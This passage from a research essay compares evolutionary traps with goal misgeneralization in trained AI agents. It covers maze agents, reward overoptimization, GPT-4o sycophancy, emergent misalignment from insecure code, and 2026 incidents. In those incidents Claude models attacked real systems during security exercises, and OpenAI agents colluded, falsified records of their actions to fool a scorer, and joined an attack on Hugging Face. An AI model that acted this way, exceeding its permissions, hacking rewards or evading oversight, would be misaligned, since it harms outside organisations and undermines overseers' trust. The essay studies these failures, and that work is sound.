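additional children. If k is 4, v is 0.5 and c is 1, he has one more child than the other man. If v falls to zero and nothing else changes, he has one fewer, and the loss L from the first section is one child. He is as good at gaining status as before, since k is still 4.

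Tyre's examples are about k. They suggest that people can still find and gain status in settings their ancestors never knew, perhaps with the kind of error Hanson describes. The wills and surveys are about v, which has been positive, zero and negative at different times. Someone who looked only at careers would conclude that the status drive survived industrialization intact, but someone who looked only at the number of children would have reached three different conclusions about rich Englishmen between 1700 and 1900, even though the men may have wanted status just as much throughout.

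## Small trained agents tested in new environments

Researchers can train the same small agent hundreds of times, change one feature of its training, and count how often it ends up pursuing the wrong goal. They can't do the same with human history, for example by rerunning the Industrial Revolution with one change to see what would have happened to the drive for status.

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations, with agents that learned simple video games from pixels. One was the agent from the first section that ran past the coin. In that game, CoinRun, the agent earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. To find out what the agent was pursuing instead, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

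The agent had two parts that learned together, an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall and hardly changed when a coin was in view. The same training had therefore produced two proxies, moving right in the actor and reaching the wall in the critic.

### Keys without chests

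Another of their games was a maze of keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opened chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

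With K keys and C chests, the most an agent can open is

min(K, C).

When keys are scarce, each extra key opens another chest, so a drive to collect keys works as well as an appetite for energy does when food is scarce. Once the agent has as many keys as there are chests, another key adds nothing. Collecting extra keys is then a link failure, because the keys are real but no longer lead to reward, while chasing pictures of keys is a recognition failure.

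The keys in a maze run out, which limits the harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show what can happen when an agent can enjoy the means indefinitely. Their imaginary agent waits in a common state, which it leaves with probability ε at each step. It then passes through a stepping stone, which costs it 1 for every step it spends there, and reaches a goal worth M before returning to the common state. A round trip takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average, so an agent that always moves on earns

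(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

per step. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, that is about 0.97.

Suppose the designers mistakenly give the stepping stone a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's. Under this reward, an agent that stays on the stepping stone earns 5 a step, and one that moves on earns about 1.03. The best policy is therefore to stay there forever, which under the true reward loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. The reward is wrong in this example, whereas Langosco and colleagues' reward was right and the agent still learned to value keys. But the arithmetic is the same for an agent that has learned to value a means for its own sake, provided it can return to the means much more easily than to the goal.

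### Goals that training behavior cannot tell apart

Suppose the coin always sits exactly at the end of the level. Let c be 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 if it doesn't, and let e be 1 if it reaches the end and 0 if it doesn't. Then the reward

w × c + (1 − w) × e

is the same for every possible run through the level, whatever the value of w. Training on such levels cannot favor an agent that wants the coin (w = 1) over one that wants to reach the end (w = 0). Which goal the agent acquires has to depend on something else, such as which one its network learns more easily.

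Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result for AI systems that answer questions. In one example, a program reads weather reports and earns a reward when its developers judge an answer correct. If every judgment during training is right, a program that reports its own beliefs will earn full reward, but so will one that predicts what the developers would judge to be true. The two programs can give different answers when the developers cannot check the answer, such as when someone asks whether the sun was shining and the report has no measurement of sunshine.

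The theorem is that a training method can't guarantee the honest program if it depends only on behavior and is indifferent between fully capable agents. It doesn't establish how often such a method would produce the other program, or rule out methods that look inside the system.

Researchers may misread the result of even a test that separates two goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently because it responded more to color than to shape.

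Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this is only partly right. When the original game shrank its picture for the agent, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when the researchers made it green instead.

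They propose that this happens because of how the agents receive colors. A screen makes yellow from red and green, and the network gets the red, green and blue parts of the picture as separate grids of numbers. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red part or by its green part. An agent that relies on red cannot see a green line on a black background, so it heads for the gem. The strength of agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how they chose between the gem and a red line.

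The agents in each of these comparisons differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the network's starting state and its training mazes. Of 512 agents that had learned to find a white line, only one both remained highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only that agent would get a misleading idea of what the procedure usually produces.

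As with the water insects that mistake roads for streams, describing the cue in human terms gives the wrong prediction.

### When the goals rarely come apart

Including a few levels in which the coin lies elsewhere can make training favor going for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and a larger percentage reduced misses further. They also changed a maze in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner, varying its position within a larger area near that corner. This helped too, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

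In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could score perfectly on the proxy and still fall short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that scores perfectly on the proxy also scores perfectly on the true goal.

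The researchers used three maze games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third game was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

An agent can fail rare levels with little effect on its average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up 1 percent of the total, an agent that fails all of them and does perfectly elsewhere loses only 0.01 on average. Training that gets this close to the best possible score may stop there. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10 percent of the total in the corner and keys games, and less than about 1 percent in the dish game. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore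 not a general threshold.

The remedy they tested is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. That shortfall, called *regret*, is the loss L from the first section, measured on a single level. If U(π, θ) is the score of policy π on level θ, training tries to make

max over θ of [max over σ of U(σ, θ) − U(π, θ)]

as small as possible, where σ runs over all the policies the agent could have followed. An agent that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. A second algorithm that searches for high regret will therefore keep choosing levels of the second kind, however rare they were at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within a small margin of the best result on this measure is also within that margin of the best score on any mix of the levels.

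Real training methods only approximate this. One method draws levels from the usual mix and reuses those with the highest estimated regret. Another also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. In the corner game, all versions of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest version combined random changes with an exact calculation of regret, and it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

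The weaker versions of the methods failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because they seldom found one to keep. When there were none, even the strongest version could work only if random changes created some.

The other failure came from estimating regret. Computing the best possible score is practical only in simple games, so the researchers also tried substituting the best score the agent had achieved on the level. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, then opening one again gives an estimated regret of zero, although the true regret is two chests. In the keys game, agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, and the method that made random changes did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate.

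Both approaches also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. This is easy to ensure for cheese in a maze, but a designer who has not foreseen a situation may not have specified the right reward for it.

Selection has the same difficulty with rare situations, because a drive that fails in 1 percent of situations reduces average fitness very little unless the failures are disastrous. Varied predators may help prey for the same reason that varied levels help agents, but nothing in nature looks for an animal's mistakes to correct them. Cuckoos come closest, because selection against their hosts' mistakes grows stronger the more the cuckoos exploit them. But the cuckoos' disguise also improves, whereas the cheese always looks the same.

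### Agents that seek the corner first

An agent that ends up seeking the cheese may have sought the corner earlier in its training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained 25 agents on a simpler corner game. The cheese could appear anywhere in 60 percent of episodes, and in the rest it was in the top left corner. The agents typically went through three stages, with fairly sudden changes between them. First they moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then they headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. They went straight to the cheese only in the last stage, so ending training sooner would have produced a competent agent with the wrong goal.

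The researchers also estimated the complexity of each solution with a measure that is lower when many nearby settings of the network's parameters work about equally well. It averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. In their theory, an idealized learner prefers a simpler but worse policy until it has seen about n episodes, where

n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret).

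If the two policies differ by 100 in complexity and 0.1 in regret, n is about 9,100. If they differ by only 0.01 in regret, because the cheese seldom leaves the corner, n rises to about 117,000. When few levels distinguish the two policies, the agent would therefore take longer to change to the right goal, possibly longer than training lasts.

Nobody has yet shown how closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner, and the experiment tested only the rough prediction that complexity increases as regret falls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for much longer made agents in the dish game only slightly more robust, so longer training may not be much of a remedy.

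### Mazes with colored shapes

Experiments so far mostly compare two candidate goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts its choices among many objects. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. There were 12 objects, combining three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red and black objects, giving 108 agents for the main analysis. For the modeling, they added agents whose mazes had also contained a worthless second object, bringing the total to 298.

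The researchers tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 object pairs, some of which included a color or shape that no agent had been trained to reach.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that an agent picks A over B with probability

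1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores of the two objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favor in the remaining pairs about 90 percent of the time, leaving out near ties.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than color. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

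Animals also learn about some cues more readily than others. In Dunlap and Stephens's fruit flies, the ancestors' environment affected which cues the flies learned about more readily. The maze agents had no ancestors, and Brown and Young attribute the agents' readiness to learn about shape to their type of network, which earlier work had also found to favor shape.

Compared with an agent trained only to seek a red cross, one trained to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Like the ground squirrels' recognition of rattlesnakes, the old preference probably lasted because little in the new environment triggered it.

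Early training could also hold back later learning. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent's preference for red things grew instead.

### Predicting values from training history

Brown and Young's model explains both effects with one rule. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises this sum to a target T. In a simplified form, each feature of the object changes from its old value to

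old value + (T − v) × s / (sum of s for the object's color and shape),

where v is the object's value before training and s is the feature's salience, meaning how strongly training affects it. Features the object doesn't have stay as they were. In geometric terms, when salience is equal, the list of values moves to the nearest point at which the object is worth T, which mathematicians call a projection.

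Suppose all features are equally salient, all values start at zero and T is 4. Training on a red cross adds 4 in total, 2 each to cross and red. A blue cross then already has a value of 2, so further training on blue crosses adds only 2 more, which raises cross to 3 and blue to 1 while red stays at 2.

| Training | Cross | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
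| Blue cross, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue cross alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the agent in the second row has to choose between a red diamond and a blue one, it should pick the red one about 73 percent of the time, even though it trained on blue things more recently. An agent trained only on blue crosses should pick the red diamond about 12 percent of the time.

The second and third rows differ only in the order of training, and the color trained first ends up with the higher value. If the two objects share no features, such as a red cross and a blue diamond, every feature ends with a value of 2 in either order. Brown and Young's agents likewise showed strong order effects only when the two objects shared a feature.

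Unequal salience changes each feature's share of the increase. The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. With Brown and Young's estimates, training a new agent on a red cross would put about two thirds of the increase on the cross shape and a third on red. For a red diamond, slightly more than half would go to red.

A worthless object in the training maze also affects what the agent learns. If the goal is a red cross and the other object is a red ring, the agent's weights on equally salient features initially change in the ratio 2 for cross, 1 for red and −1 for ring. Learning concentrates on the feature that distinguishes the two objects, as in Ghirlanda and Enquist's model.

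The rule closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of how animals learn that one event predicts another. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts a shock, and a light then always accompanies the tone, the rat learns little about the light. This effect, called *blocking*, occurs because the tone already predicts the shock, leaving hardly any shortfall for the light to make up. The model also describes *overshadowing*, as when quolls learn to avoid toads by taste and so fail to learn how toads look or smell.

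These parallels are with learning within one lifetime, which resembles an agent's training more closely than evolution does. Selection might work similarly. An insect that already finds water reliably by polarized light would gain little from a second cue until it encountered a road that reflects similarly polarized light. This is a guess based on the model, and the experiments on water insects did not test it.

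From training history alone, the model predicted the favored object about 88 percent of the time, or 79 percent when the researchers excluded trials in which agents reached neither object. The 90 percent reported above was for an easier task, predicting an agent's choices from its other choices. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training was right 77 percent of the time, so early training matters. A version that left out the order of the stages was almost as accurate as the full model, so the order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation.

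The model also worked on types of training it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, its error for agents trained on two objects was about half that of random guessing.

### Limits of the toy settings

Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They trained a single agent for each history. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much can depend on the seed. The model also assumes that an object's value is a sum over its features. That suits colored shapes, but it could not represent an agent that likes red crosses and blue rings but not blue crosses or red rings.

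Details of the games may explain why shape had more influence in this experiment and color had more in Langosco and colleagues'. An agent could find the yellow line by either its red or its green part, but Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each appeared in only one of the three grids of numbers. Neither result supports a general claim that trained networks prefer shapes or colors.

More varied training also had different effects across these experiments. Training on levels that separated the cheese from the corner made agents more likely to seek the cheese, but in Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more kinds of object. An agent trained on many goals may therefore learn to pursue many things without becoming better at recognizing the one its designers want.

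All these networks started with random parameters and learned only their game, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of text before anyone trains it to pursue a task. The maze agents also stopped learning before the tests, so when an agent ran past the coin and got no reward, this could not change what it did on the next level. These tests therefore show how agents with a proxy goal behave when nothing corrects it, as with the mayflies on the road.

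## Language models outside their training conditions

Unlike the maze agents, a language model first learns from text to imitate many kinds of writer, including dishonest and malicious ones. Its developers then train it, often with rewards, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody has read all the text it learned from, so it can be hard to tell which conditions are new to it.

### Optimizing for predicted approval

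Developers want answers that people find good, but people can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. They then train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The reward model typically estimates the chance that a person would prefer one answer to another from the difference between their scores, using the same formula Brown and Young used for their maze agents. The developers then train the language model to get high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the one that scores highest.

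A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor target for training. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people compared answers of 50 to 400 words and usually preferred the longer one because it explained more. A reward model that adds a point for every 100 words would predict most of their choices correctly. But a language model trained on its scores can get 20 points by writing 2,000 words, when 400 would have served readers better. The score keeps rising with length, much as the water insects' attraction keeps rising with polarization, and training continually changes the answers to raise the score.

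To measure this effect, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed to know the true quality of more answers than they could practically ask people to rate, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold-standard model's choices between answers, then optimized language models for the proxy's scores. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers call this *overoptimization*.

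With reinforcement learning, the change in the gold-standard score roughly followed

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far this training has shifted the model's outputs. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the second reward model. The gold-standard score peaks when d is e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is about 2.7 times that. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at a d of about 2.7 and has lost all its gain by about 7.4. Halving β moves the peak to about 20.

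Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with these methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that training also exploited other cues. A simple parabola in d fitted their results about as well as the formula above, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact curve. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues also did not find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons.

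This is a recognition failure because a high score stops being a cue that people would like an answer when the answer is unlike those that people compared. But in both experiments one model judged another, so the results do not show exactly where human readers would have noticed the decline.

### The flattering update of April 2025

People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, so even predicting approval perfectly would leave a problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

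OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A small shift in weights could be enough to make training favor flattery, even if neither signal changes. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has weight w and the clicks have weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores higher overall as long as w is above 0.4. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.35 would therefore give the flattering answer the higher score.

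OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial also measured approval, so it had the same weakness as the clicks. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can click within seconds of reading an answer, but the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. The gannets that followed fishing boats learned from a similarly quick reward.

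If the model's proxy goal was users' approval, this was a link failure, since users did approve but their approval no longer meant that the answer had helped them. But OpenAI had changed the reward, so the model may have learned what the new reward favored. In that case, a badly chosen objective explains the episode at least as well as a proxy goal that failed in new conditions. OpenAI also made several changes at once and called its diagnosis early, so the clicks may not have been the main cause.

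### Insecure code and malicious advice

Training a model to do one bad thing can lead it to do others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hired killer to a user who had had enough of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the same training, the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

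The insecure code alone does not explain this. In one comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the same code but had the user explicitly ask for a security flaw, for instance to teach a class. The model trained on these examples did not become misaligned in the same way. The researchers infer that the spread of misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to show. Slipping a flaw into someone's program can suggest malice in a way that giving a teacher a flawed example does not.

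We can illustrate the effect of rewording the request by treating training as if it weighed two explanations of each answer, that the assistant is malicious or that it is helpful. Suppose a malicious assistant would put a flaw in half of its programs and a helpful one would do so by accident in 1 percent. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for the flaw, either assistant would nearly always supply it, so the odds hardly change. Training does not literally weigh explanations, but the result resembles the blocking effect described in the previous section, because the request already explains the flaw and leaves little for a change of character to explain.

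The misalignment was also stronger in conditions closer to training. The researchers trained other models on number sequences that GPT-4o had written after being told to be evil and misaligned. They left this instruction out of the training data, but the sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. These models gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Asking for answers as Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation might have thought it safe.

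Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the bad behavior is scattered and does not seem to serve any particular goal. The behavior is therefore neither a recognition failure nor a link failure. They also review evidence from other studies that features inside the networks are involved, including one that resembles a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, and unrelated questions then activate it.

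Lack of training variety was part of the problem. The training examples did not distinguish writing insecure code from acting maliciously, just as levels with the coin at the end did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. In one of the reviewed studies, misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 percent of the examples. These results are limited because GPT-4o graded the answers, most of the studies used data written at least partly by other models, and Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict harm in practice.

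Misalignment can also spread from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking. Researchers put this version in a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack from that summer, with a task it could not complete honestly. It carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did.

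### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's assessment mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organizations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In July 2026 Anthropic had explained three of the incidents by saying that the models seemed to mistake the real internet for part of the exercise. That would make those three incidents recognition failures, much like the jewel beetles' mistake about bottles.

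Anthropic later doubted this explanation and tested it by rerunning the models from various points in the record with some of the evidence altered. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. But when researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1 percent of cases.

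When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, researchers added stronger evidence that the systems were real. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, the same as before. Only an outright statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns.

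Mistaking reality for a simulation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The behavior looks more like a link failure, because persistence helps a model succeed and harms nobody in an isolated exercise, but it harmed outsiders on the open internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and attacked it. When researchers questioned the model at various points in the record, it identified the company as real 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time it said it had permission to access the system. Its main reason was that it could reach the company's website from the exercise. This would have been a reliable cue in a properly isolated exercise, because every machine within reach would be part of the exercise.

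The reruns support the interpretation that Opus 4.7 failed to recognize that it lacked permission, not that it failed to recognize that the company was real. It acted against the company's system in about 69 percent of unaltered reruns and 67 percent of those with further proof that the company was real. A notice on the system forbidding access lowered the rate to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading data. A direct prohibition from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

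A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognized a real company and stopped. In reruns from that point, however, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the systems were real, it always stopped. In another test they told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. After its practice machine failed, it then gave up within four turns every time. So an acceptable way to quit might have prevented this incident. (In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did try to quit, but another configuration error kept the exercise running.)

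Some of this behavior may have come from the models' own recent actions rather than from a lasting goal. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40 percent when the model took three more turns after the reminder.

Anthropic also searched its training records but did not find a single root cause. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These episodes became rarer as training continued, so training does not seem to have steadily rewarded them. But many training tasks do take place in simulations, which may have biased the models toward concluding that an environment was simulated when they were uncertain.

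### A scorer that did not exist

OpenAI's agents caused a larger incident in July 2026, also during a security test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organization METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to do.

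Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, and they could have submitted these answers for full marks. But a research paper they had read about the test led them to expect a scorer that would check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

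Ajeya Cotra (2026), another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she expected to find agents stealing answers. Their proxy goal seems better described as passing the scorer's inspection. The agents themselves put pressure on this proxy by trying to pass without doing what the test was meant to measure. That is a link failure, because a pass obtained this way would no longer show any skill. There was also a recognition failure, since the paper described a different scorer from the one the agents faced.

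What the agents chose to falsify may be a clue to where the proxy came from. They put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their written reasoning, though a scorer with the full record could have read it. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading this reasoning, or may have got the idea from the paper.

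A drive to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many were eager to help their peers. The test itself may also be largely to blame. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs could not be broken in the required way, which would leave agents assigned those programs no honest way to pass.

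OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved, so METR could not rerun it with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with its own models. The investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behavior arose in training. It is therefore unclear whether the agents had learned a general drive to satisfy scorers or were responding to an unusually bad test.

### Training that carried over to new tests

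Training can also carry over the way developers want, but writing down a principle doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's training already took into account whether answers followed its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. GPT-4o still became sycophantic when the balance of rewards changed.

Anthropic has had some success with tasks that reward restraint. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. After the incidents, it compared the released model with a version that had the same training up to a midway point but then trained on a wider range of such tasks.

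The comparison used 12 simulated scenarios designed to bring out *biased reasoning*, in which a model bends the evidence or the rules to justify carrying on. Another model graded the results from 1 to 10, where 1 was the best score.

| Version of the model | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through training | 6 | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Trained further with more restraint tasks | 2 | 2.8 |

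None of the scenarios had been used in training, so the restraint carried over to new situations, as we would expect from varied training. In an ordinary task, finishing the job and doing what the developers want earn the same reward, but an impossible task separates the two, as moving the cheese out of the corner did for the maze agents. The scenarios were not very different from the training tasks, though, since in both the model had to accept a limit that stood in the way of success. The rewards for the released Mythos 5 also penalized unnecessary questions to the user, which may explain part of the gap.

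Good behavior can also spread from narrow training. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which a few harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment of a model already trained on bad ones, even when the harmless examples all came from a single unrelated subject. Their own models trained on insecure code also kept some effects of earlier training, since they typically still refused openly harmful requests.

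Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs of a simulated security exercise modeled on the incidents, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The only solution to the exercise lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic's two newer models did something severely harmful only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. The results therefore don't show how often they would do the same on real systems they mistook for simulated ones.

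## Which features separate failures from successes

Thirst and the water insects' attraction to polarized light both rely on a simple proxy, but thirst still works in a modern city, while the insects lay their eggs on asphalt. The table compares ten drives and trained systems by eight features that might explain such differences. "Training variety" refers to past conditions that separated the proxy goal from the objective, and "costlier error" refers to the mistake that did more harm under the old conditions.

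| Case | Cues | Response beyond the familiar range | Corrective feedback | Training variety | Costlier error | Pressure on the proxy | Separating proxy from objective | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water insects | often one | keeps rising | none | low | laying on land | none | easy | sensory | fails |
| Cuckoo hosts | several | varies | late | high | losing a brood | strong | easy | sensory | mixed |
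| Quolls and toads | several | unknown | usually fatal | low | missing a meal | none | easy | sensory | fails |
| Appetite | several | peaks for sugar | quick for fullness, slow for fat | low | eating too little | strong | easy | sensory | harms health |
| Thirst | several | stops at a set point | quick | high | either | weak | hard | bodily state | works |
| Sexual desire | several | unknown | none | low | missing a mate | strong | easy | mostly sensory | fewer births |
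| Wish for children | several | stops at a few | none | low | neglecting a child | weak | hard | partly a concept | partly works |
| Status | many, learned | keeps rising | quick for rank, none for births | high for markers | unknown | some | easy | probably a concept | varies |
| Coin agent | one or two | keeps going right | none | low | none | none | easy | sensory | fails |
| Reward-model training | many | keeps rising | none | low | unknown | strong | easy | learned | fails past a point |

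Feedback counts here only if the individual survives it and it relates to the objective. A quoll that eats a toad gets a clear signal but usually dies, and a person who gains rank learns nothing about how many grandchildren they will have. The pressure comes from cuckoos, food companies, couples who use contraception and, in reward-model training, the algorithm that adjusts the language model. The target of a wish for children is partly a concept, because the wish requires at least the idea of a child who does not exist yet.

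Most of these entries are judgments rather than measurements. Ease of separation is the only feature that matches the results in every case, and this is partly circular, because a proxy looks easy to separate from its target once someone has done it. Two centuries ago, few people would have guessed that sweetness could come without energy. Ten cases are also too few to isolate the effects of eight features. For example, thirst has quick feedback, faces little pressure and tracks a state inside the body, and any of these might protect it.

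### What makes a trap likely

In 2013 the biologists Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih proposed a framework for predicting which animals fall into evolutionary traps. According to their paper's abstract, quoted in ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps*, the framework combines cost–benefit reasoning, signal detection theory and *reaction norms*, which are curves showing how a response changes with a cue.

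*Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* (Zimmer, 2013) describes the main predictions: the more closely something resembles a cue an animal's ancestors relied on, the more likely the animal is to be fooled by it, especially if that cue was reliable. The risk is also higher if ignoring the cue used to be disastrous. Zimmer's example is a Cuban tree frog that swallowed a Christmas light. For the frog's ancestors, a small glow on a tree meant an insect.

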